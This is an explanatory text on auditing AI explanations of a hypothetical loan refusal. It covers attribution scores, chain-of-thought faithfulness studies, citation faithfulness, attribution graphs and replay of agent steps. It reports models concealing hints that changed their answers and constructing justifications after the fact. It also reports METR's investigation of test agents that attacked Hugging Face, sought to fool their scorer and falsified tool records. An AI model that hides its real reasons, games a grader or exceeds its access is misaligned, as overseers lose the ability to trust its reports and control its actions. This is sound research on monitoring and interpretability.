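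Other kinds of explanation can greatly reduce the number of tests an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one input, such as postcode. An auditor working by trial and error would compare pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If postcode changed the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, the auditor would need to test about 300 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one with different decisions.

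Suppose the bank also answers each query with a *counterfactual explanation*, the nearest application that would get the opposite decision. If the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted inputs, one query is enough to tell whether it uses postcode. The nearest application with the opposite decision differs in every input that has a weight, so if its postcode is the same, postcode has no weight. Explanations that describe a region of similar decisions gave no such reduction in the worst case, though they reduced the number of queries in typical experiments. The proofs assume that the bank answers truthfully and that the auditor knows what type of model it uses. Slack and colleagues' experiment shows why an auditor may not want to assume that the answers are truthful.

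### What to record beside a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for publications that rely on input-importance scores, and *The Attribution Impossibility* offers a template for disclosing instability. A loan record can be shorter. The entry below assumes that version 4.1 is a neural network that returns 0.25 and behaves like the version of A-17 with independent factors.

| Item | Entry for A-17 |
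|---|---|
| Method | SHAP, calculated exactly over all eight combinations, in bits |
| Baseline | Each fact set to "unknown", a value that also occurred in the training data |
| Model version | Credit model 4.1, with the hash of its file |
| Scores | Missed payment 1.585; high debt ratio 1; stable job −1 |
| Test result | With debts unknown, the estimate fell to 0.143, as the scores predict. With low debts, it fell to 0.10. |

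For a language model, the entry would also have to list the words being explained, what the software held fixed, and which text could receive a score. If the method samples orders, the record should include the number of orders and the random seed so that others can repeat the calculation.

The 0.10 figure is the most useful to the applicant because it shows that the bank would have lent to her if her debts had been low. The bank got it by running the model once more, without any attribution method. If that run had contradicted the importance scores, the bank should have recorded both and based its letter to the applicant on the run.

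## Are a model's stated reasons and citations the ones it acted on?

A language model can also write out its reasons, which are easier to read than importance scores and take almost no effort to collect. Suppose the bank uses a language model for applications close to the threshold. The model reads the applicant's folder, recommends approval or refusal, and fills in a "rationale" field in the log. For A-17 it writes: "Refuse. The applicant has high debts for her income and has missed a payment (credit file F-802)."

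The rationale is text that the model produced, like the recommendation. A well-protected log can prove that the model wrote it, but not that these two facts led to the refusal. The same limit applies to a graph in which a language model describes its own decision, but not to one that contains the rules the system ran. The folder might also contain a note that the bank refused the applicant a credit card in June. If that note was decisive, the rationale leaves out something important, because the June refusal relied on the same stranger's credit file and the missed payment would have counted against her twice.

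Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems presented this reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable.

### The hint experiment

Language models often write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones. A common test of whether this text is faithful has four steps:

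1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

The result is the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. The bank could run the same test on A-17 by giving the model the folder with and without the June note.

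In 2023, Turpin and other researchers showed that hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, changed models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models and cites later cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint they had used.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

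Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions covered academic subjects and graduate-level science. The table gives the results for five kinds of hint, with an invented equivalent for the bank. The sixth kind, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed a model's answer.

| Hint in the experiment | Possible equivalent in A-17's folder | Acknowledged |
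|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | The June refusal | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | A branch manager's opinion | 53.9% |
| A hidden data field gives this answer | A form with "refuse" already filled in | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | A memo saying that the bank's reviewers expect refusals | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | A leaked decision from another lender | 79.4% |

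The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer (7,161 of 10,276). The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor of the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

The 10,276 cases came from 29,880 runs with these five hints, so in about one run in ten the hint changed the answer and the model didn't acknowledge it.

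### What counts as acknowledging a hint

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher judges the reasoning. For the main results, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for key phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and accepted any match. The overall rate was 82.6 per cent with the second method and 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3 and 53.9 per cent respectively.

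For A-17, the model might write, "The bank refused her in June, but I should look at the facts," and then argue for refusal from her debts alone. A search for "June" would count this as an acknowledgement, but it wouldn't show whether the June refusal affected the recommendation.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints in Young's experiment, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the difference. Nobody labelled the cases by hand to check either of Young's methods. Each study found that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, but a bank can't apply a percentage from one of these studies to its own model.

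Whether a model reports what influenced it also depends on the kind of information. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Most of what influences a lending model would be ordinary, useful-looking information like the June note, so tests with suspicious hints may make its rationales look more complete than they are.

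*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can reason faithfully without mentioning the hint. A hint may change the written steps, and those steps may then produce the answer. The model also acknowledged the hint more often when allowed to write more, as much as 90 per cent of the time in some settings. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning fake, but it helps the applicant less. If the June note led the model to treat her debts as more serious, "high debts" might be a real step in its reasoning, but she would still need to know about the note to contest the result.

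Models also give unfaithful reasons when researchers haven't planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and changed their argument to support it. A bank could ask whether A-17 is riskier than another application, and then whether the other application is riskier than A-17. If the model answers yes both times, with a different plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments didn't determine the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this research, but not entirely faithful.

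### The reasoning and the rationale

For each decision, a log can hold both the model's chain of thought and the shorter rationale it gives with its answer. Young searched the two texts for key phrases and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

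Young interprets this gap as suppression. Part of it may instead arise because the models were told to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, if the bank keeps only the rationale for an audit, it discards the text more likely to mention the June refusal.

The chain of thought can also show a model constructing a justification. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot) quotes Claude Opus 4.8 concluding that the answer to a biology question was A, then writing, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." Someone who saw only a tidy biological argument for D would have no reason to doubt it.

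### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

The written reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model couldn't have got there without writing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, has to write out some of its reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only forwards through them. To use a result from a late layer in further calculation, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must therefore go through the text, which acts as working memory.

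On an easier task, the model may still write down its reasoning out of habit, but it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text is then weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless, since the model could have done the reasoning that mattered internally. Even on a hard task, some of the reasoning may never appear in the text.

Emmons and other researchers found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning became a necessary part of its computation when tasks were difficult enough, according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Dhoot repeated their work on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When using a hint required calculation, they gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint about as rarely as they gave that answer with no hint. Dhoot adds that whether a model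 needs the written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, so a bank would have to test the model it uses.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad and not as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can contain enough for a developer to notice misconduct even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer.

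The recommendation on A-17 is easy enough that a modern language model could weigh the three facts and the note without writing anything down, so its two-sentence rationale is the kind that deserves the least trust. If the bank asked the model to work out the applicant's real income from twelve months of irregular payments, the model would probably have to write down intermediate totals, which an auditor could check.

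Editing a model's written reasoning is a direct test of whether the model used it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes before letting the model answer. The bank could change "monthly income €2,400" to "€4,200" in the model's saved reasoning and ask it to continue. If the recommendation never changed after such edits, the model probably wasn't using the figure. A change would show that the figure mattered, though something the model never wrote down might have mattered too.

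Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. Young's results show no simple link with size, but an auditor still can't assume that a newer model's reasoning will be easier to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

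### Inferring motives from written reasoning

An investigation in the summer of 2026 had to rely on such text. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant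 messages.

The investigators asked whether the agents wanted answers to their tasks or information about the *scorer*, the program that would grade them. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag every reason each agent expressed.

| Reason expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
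| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When asked for one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, but cautioned that the investigators hadn't had time to inspect the tags in detail and that the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

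There are good reasons to take these stated motives seriously. The agents probably needed their chains of thought as working memory for their long, difficult tasks. The motives also fit what the agents did, since much of their collective effort before the attack went into finding ways to fool the scorer. Although some agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, METR found that they didn't seem interested in altering their chains of thought.

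The records also had weaknesses. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. GPT-5.6 Sol served as an analyst but also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. In its analysis it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed the report to include no more than thirty original snippets of reasoning.

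Most importantly for the question of motive, the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. They therefore couldn't test whether new agents would still join an attack if given full information about the scorer. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* raised the same problem. The transcripts are strong evidence that nearly all of the 100 agents expressed an interest in the scorer. It is reasonable to infer that this interest made them join, but nobody has tested that.

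### Citations

The rationale for A-17 cites credit file F-802, so a reader can open the file and check whether it supports the rationale. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement and *faithful* if the model relied on the document to produce the statement. A model that already has an answer can look for a document that agrees with it, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. In the paper's tests, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

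If the June note mentions the missed payment, the model might rely on the note but cite F-802 because a credit file looks more authoritative. The citation would be correct, since F-802 does show a missed payment. But if the agency replaced F-802 with the right file and the bank ran the model again, the model could still recommend refusal because of the note.

A correct citation is useful even if it is unfaithful, because the reader can check the statement against the document. But it can't show what would happen to the decision if the document were wrong. To find that out, the bank has to change the folder and run the model several times on each version, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. The table gives invented results for two situations.

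| Documents in the folder | Refusals in 20 runs, situation A | Refusals in 20 runs, situation B |
|---|---|---|
| F-802 and the June note | 18 | 18 |
| June note only | 17 | 18 |
| F-802 only | 7 | 18 |
| Neither | 5 | 4 |

In situation A, the model relied mainly on the note, and the citation of F-802 is misleading. In situation B, either document alone was enough. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, so the bank also has to remove them together.

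Even situation A doesn't show whether the note caused A-17's refusal in the original run. The model still refused seven times out of 20 without the note, so some of the 18 refusals would probably have happened anyway, possibly including A-17's.

The bank could also replace F-802 with a file that shows no missed payments, which avoids the unfamiliar gaps that can distort deletion tests. Similarly, in a knowledge graph, the bank could delete or alter the link from the applicant to the missed payment, or every route between them, and see whether the recommendation changes.

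### Training models to report their reasons

Developers could also try to make models better at reporting what influenced them. *CRoS* (2026) proposes a training reward that uses scrambled chains of thought and aims to improve both accuracy and faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, it takes open-ended questions that a model answers correctly and adds a hint suggesting a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, another model checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Open-ended questions make the test cleaner than four-option ones would, because the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

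But this score counts only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model could score well by mentioning everything that looks like a hint, including hints it ignored. For A-17, such a model would list the June note in every rationale, and the applicant couldn't tell when the note had affected the decision. A fuller test would add cases where the hint was present but had no effect, and count false acknowledgements.

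Korbak and colleagues warn more generally that if developers reward reasoning for its appearance, such as being short or inoffensive, a model may learn to write text that reflects its decisions less accurately. They also think some direct training of the reasoning could make models safer, and that researchers don't yet know how much is harmless.

Young cites another approach, by Lyu and other researchers, in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is part of the decision, much like the bank's rule engine, so the model doesn't have to describe itself. But the program doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did. Many questions also don't translate into a program, such as whether an applicant's explanation for a missed payment is believable.

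### How to label the rationale field

The bank can keep the rationale, but the label should claim no more than the bank has checked.

| What the bank has done | Label it can justify |
|---|---|
| Stored the text | Reasons stated by the model; influence not tested |
| Compared the citations with the documents | Cited documents support the statements; influence not tested |
| Edited the model's reasoning and continued from there | Recommendation changed in a stated number of runs after the edit |
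| Changed a document and run the model again | Refused in 18 of 20 runs with the June note and in 7 of 20 without it |

The last test would strengthen the field most, because it measures how the evidence affects the recommendation without relying on the model's description. It has to include documents that the rationale doesn't mention. The bank would have missed the effect of the June note if it had tested only the two facts in A-17's rationale. Evidence from inside the model, such as an attribution graph, could suggest other influences to test.

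The label also affects how the bank can meet its legal duty to explain the refusal to the applicant. If the bank copied an untested rationale into its letter, it would be presenting the model's text as its own finding.

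## Can the model's internal computation be put on record?

The bank can run the language model with and without the June note to learn whether the note affects the recommendation, but this doesn't show what the model computes in between. If the bank has the model's parameters, it could save every number the model calculates before producing the word "Refuse". Nobody could read these numbers, because they have no labels. An *attribution graph* is an attempt to organise them into a diagram of labelled steps.

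### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and other layers that process the information at each token with units called *neurons*. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so labels for neurons would not be very informative. The researchers therefore trace the computation through a substitute that is easier to interpret.

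1. They train a second network, the *transcoder*, to reproduce the neurons' output using *features*. These are units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
2. They run one prompt. The transcoder makes mistakes, so the software adds a correction wherever its output differs from the original. Each correction becomes an *error node*, a contribution to the calculation that nobody can interpret. The software also fixes the attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information from, at their original values.
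3. They calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output.
4. They *prune* the graph by removing the nodes and links with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
5. They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

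The influence in step 3 is a feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose the graph for A-17 contains a feature that promotes the word "Refuse". The table gives invented figures for its inputs.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Earlier refusal" feature | 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| "Missed payment" feature | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 31.25% |
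| "Stable job" feature | 2 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 12.5% |
| Error node | | | 0.30 | 18.75% |

The contributions add up to 1.20, the total input to the "Refuse" feature. To prune the graph, the software ignores the minus signs and converts the contributions to shares. It multiplies the shares along each route, then adds the results. If the June note supplies 80 per cent of the input to the "earlier refusal" feature, the note's influence on "Refuse" by that route is 0.80 × 0.375, or 30 per cent.

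Nearly a fifth of the influence comes from the error node and is unexplained. The stable job has the smallest share, so pruning could remove the only fact in the applicant's favour.

### Why this isn't a factor graph

A reader can recalculate a factor graph with different facts, but an attribution graph contains only the activations from one run. If the bank changed the folder, the attention patterns and error nodes would change too, and the software would have to make a new graph. The contributions in an attribution graph also aren't probabilities or weights of evidence.

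An attribution graph also describes a stand-in for the model rather than the model itself. In a test on a small research model, the stand-in without corrections chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. With corrections, its outputs match the original's exactly, but the two could still reach them in different ways. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which is why step 5 is necessary.

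### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, they asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other computed the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The graph for the longer prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, contained the same features.

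To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features in the original model, setting each to the negative of its normal value.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit route weakened and the size route stayed mostly intact; the model answered 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The model answered 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size route weakened and the last-digit route stayed intact |
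| A 6 plus a 9 | The model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers |

The first result looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. By the same logic, the second result should have been 92, so the researchers advise against drawing much from the exact numbers. The experiments show that the answer depended on two routes that the model's account left out, but they can't rule out some carrying in a part of the calculation missing from the graph.

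Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped how it adds. A lending model could similarly have learned to write convincing refusal letters without learning to describe its own calculations.

A second case is closer to a biased recommendation. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included a person's answer, 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine directly, and the graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", the answer moved away from 0.8. If a branch manager wrote "this one should be a refusal" in a note, a graph might similarly show that the model worked backward from the refusal to its reasons.

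### What the graphs leave out

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their own method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples cover only a small part of what the model did. Most of the prompts were much shorter than a loan applicant's folder.

The gaps vary from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give two scores for a sample graph of a sentence ending "available via telephone". Features and tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but the graph traced only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest began in error nodes. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had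 led the model to refuse.

Pruning makes the record less complete. For another prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 70 per cent, while lighter pruning kept 236 nodes and gave 87 per cent.

The fixed attention patterns are a more serious problem for A-17. A graph shows the information that attention moved, but not why attention took it from that place. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marked B as the correct answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. A model reading a loan folder relies largely on attention to find the relevant lines among many others. The graph might show that the June refusal made the word "Refuse" more likely without showing why attention selected that note instead of the employment contract.

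Graphs also normally include only active features. If the model has a feature for doubting whether a file belongs to the right person, and something suppressed it when the model read F-802, the graph would not show the suppression. An analyst would have to suspect it and compare the run with one in which the feature was active.

The tests in step 5 are weaker than they may look. Because the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, suppressing a feature will almost certainly affect the features directly linked to it. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are better evidence. To change the answer, the researchers often had to push features well below zero, and they usually reported the layer where the intervention had the most effect. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions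 became much less accurate many layers after the change.

### Labour, computing and storage

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes considerable time and effort. People also mislabel features. The researchers thought, from text examples alone, that the feature for adding 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". They found the error by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but no such complete test exists for a feature labelled "unreliable borrower".

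Most of the computing happens once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with two billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with nine billion. If the bank replaced its model, it would probably have to train a new transcoder.

Each graph explains one token. Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce millions of links. If each link took 12 bytes, five million would take 60 megabytes, and a pruned graph with 50,000 links would take 0.6 megabytes. The bank could easily store a pruned graph for the word "Refuse", but it would need dozens more to cover the two-sentence rationale. Someone would also have to interpret them all.

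Outsiders can now try the method with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed and Anthropic released. It makes and displays graphs and lets users intervene on features, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, also presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations. A bank that rents a closed model can't use these tools on it, because they require access to the model's internals.

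### Reading words from inside the model

A newer method produces lists of words instead of graphs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the model's internal state would alter its final state, at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix, *J*, for the layer. To read an internal state *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step for choosing a word:

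word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *norm* rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the internal state tends to make the model write, now or later.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests the lens found "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

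For A-17, the lens might list "fraud" while the model reads the credit file, even though no document mentions fraud. That would give the bank good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show that suspicion of fraud caused the refusal, because the lens measures what such an internal state does on average, not what it did in this run. To find out, the bank would have to remove the fraud representation and see whether the recommendation changed.

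The lists would take up much less storage than graphs, since the bank could reuse the same matrices for every application. But the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could miss "debt-to-income ratio". Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppressing the representations the lens reads still leaves a model able to write fluently and make many automatic inferences. An easy lending recommendation might be one of those inferences, and the lists could then miss what led to it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a small reproduction on an open model step by step, so outsiders can at least try the technique.

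### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether explanations of this general kind depend on the analyst. The study examined *circuits*, the parts of a network that an analyst identifies as responsible for a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, from 2019, and its task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name.

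An analyst looking for a circuit must choose, among other things, how to switch off parts of the network and how to measure the effect. Mahale combined options from published software in 15,840 ways, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the AI Act, listing the layers mainly responsible for the computation and how widely it was spread.

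Two statements drawn at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5 per cent) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Standardising some of the choices reduced but didn't eliminate the disagreement.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs of statements that differ |
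|---|---|
| Model, task and software | 73.2% |
| The same, plus the measure of a circuit's effect | 59.4% |
| Model, task, software and circuit size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

The 73.2 per cent figure includes circuits that a competent analyst would probably reject, so it isn't the rate at which careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got the answer right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Even among circuits of equal size with between 100 and 2,000 connections, 43 to 58 per cent of pairs gave different statements. The very largest circuits always agreed, but so did random ones of that size, because circuits that large touch every part of the network.

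The 73.2 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to attribution graphs made with transcoders, which Mahale didn't test. These graphs involve at least as many choices, including the transcoder's size, the pruning threshold and the labels. A repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, is planned but not yet done. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites the figure and adds that stable evidence could still identify the wrong cause.

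Mahale proposes that a company should file such an explanation only if one statement covers a large enough share of the defensible analyses. The loosest threshold in the study was 80 per cent, but the most common statement covered only 41.1 per cent.

### Could the bank file a graph for A-17?

If the bank runs an open model and has a transcoder for it, it could attach an attribution graph to A-17's record today as an experimental analysis. But it shouldn't file the graph as the explanation of the refusal or base the applicant's letter on it. The method often fails even on short prompts, and a recommendation based on a folder of documents depends heavily on attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

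An attribution graph might still show how the model interpreted the documents, which the other records don't. The knowledge graph shows only which documents the model received, and the repeated runs show only which ones affected its recommendation. In a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt didn't name a diagnosis, but the graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis it had also represented.

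A graph for A-17 might similarly contain a feature for the applicant's nationality, activated by her surname. The bank could then change the surname in the folder and run the model again. If the recommendation changed, that would be far stronger evidence than the graph that the surname had affected it.

A second analyst would need more than a picture of the graph to check it.

| Item to keep | Purpose |
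|---|---|
| The model, the full text of the folder and the word explained | To run the same computation |
| The transcoder | To get the same features |
| The unpruned graph and the pruning thresholds | To see what the first analyst removed |
| The labels and groups, with the texts behind them | To dispute an interpretation |
| Every intervention, with its strength, layers and result | To repeat the tests, including those that failed |
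| The share of influence from error nodes | To see how much has no explanation |

With these, the second analyst could reproduce the bank's graph. To find out whether the conclusion depends on the bank's choices, the analyst would also have to make graphs with a different transcoder and different pruning thresholds, and report how many supported the same conclusion.

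## What must be kept to test later which step caused an agent's decision?

An attribution graph explains one token from one run of a model. If the bank gives A-17 to an agent, the refusal comes from a series of model calls, searches and tool calls, and the agent chooses each step based on the results so far. To find out which step led to the refusal, an investigator has to rerun the sequence with one step changed, so the bank must have kept enough material to do that.

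### Why a trace doesn't show the cause

A *trace* lists an agent's steps in order, with their inputs and outputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carried out a decision the agent had already made, even though it is the most obvious step to blame.

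Steps that follow a mistake can also look worse than the mistake, because they build on it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". If the agent opened the wrong person's credit file for A-17, the trace might contain one ordinary file request followed by a page of damaging remarks about missed payments.

Asking another model to read the trace doesn't reliably identify the decisive step. According to Shah, the best accuracy was about 14 per cent on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. High scores on such tests can also mislead. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing tests, whose answers are labels assigned by people or models. This method did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step could be confirmed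 by replay.

Canale and Soulis instead judge a diagnosis by whether it fixes the run. A model reads a failed run from a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. Because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the replacement, the software also continues five times from the original action and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the replacement.

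On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models weren't statistically reliable. Forcing a strong model to replace the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. A successful repair shows that a different action at that step could have made the run succeed, but the first error may still have occurred at an earlier step.

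### A-17 as a four-step chain

Even with replay, "the effect of a step" can mean several things. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a single-author draft from September 2026, Mahale separates them with a chain of four steps that is simple enough to check by hand. Adapted to A-17, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one of two letter templates at random.
2. It opens one of two credit files under the applicant's name at random. F-802 shows a missed payment and the other file is clean.
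3. It picks one of two page layouts at random.
4. It sets a risk flag. With probability 0.9 (*q* in the paper), the flag matches the file, so it is on for F-802 and off for the clean file. Otherwise it is the opposite.

The template and layout have no influence on the result. The file has a weight of 0.5 (*w*), and the flag has the rest:

risk score = 0.5 × file + 0.5 × flag

F-802 counts as 1 and the clean file as 0. The flag counts as 1 if on and 0 if off. In the original run, the agent opened F-802. The software then set the flag by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and any number below 0.9 makes the flag match the file. It drew 0.77, so the agent switched the flag on. Because the agent had opened F-802 and the flag was on, the risk score was 1.

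### Three ways to measure a step's effect

Each measure starts by letting the agent choose again at one step, with the same options and odds as before. The effect is the average risk score after the new choice, minus the original score. The measures differ in what happens to the later steps:

- For the *total effect with fresh randomness*, the agent makes every later choice again with new random numbers.
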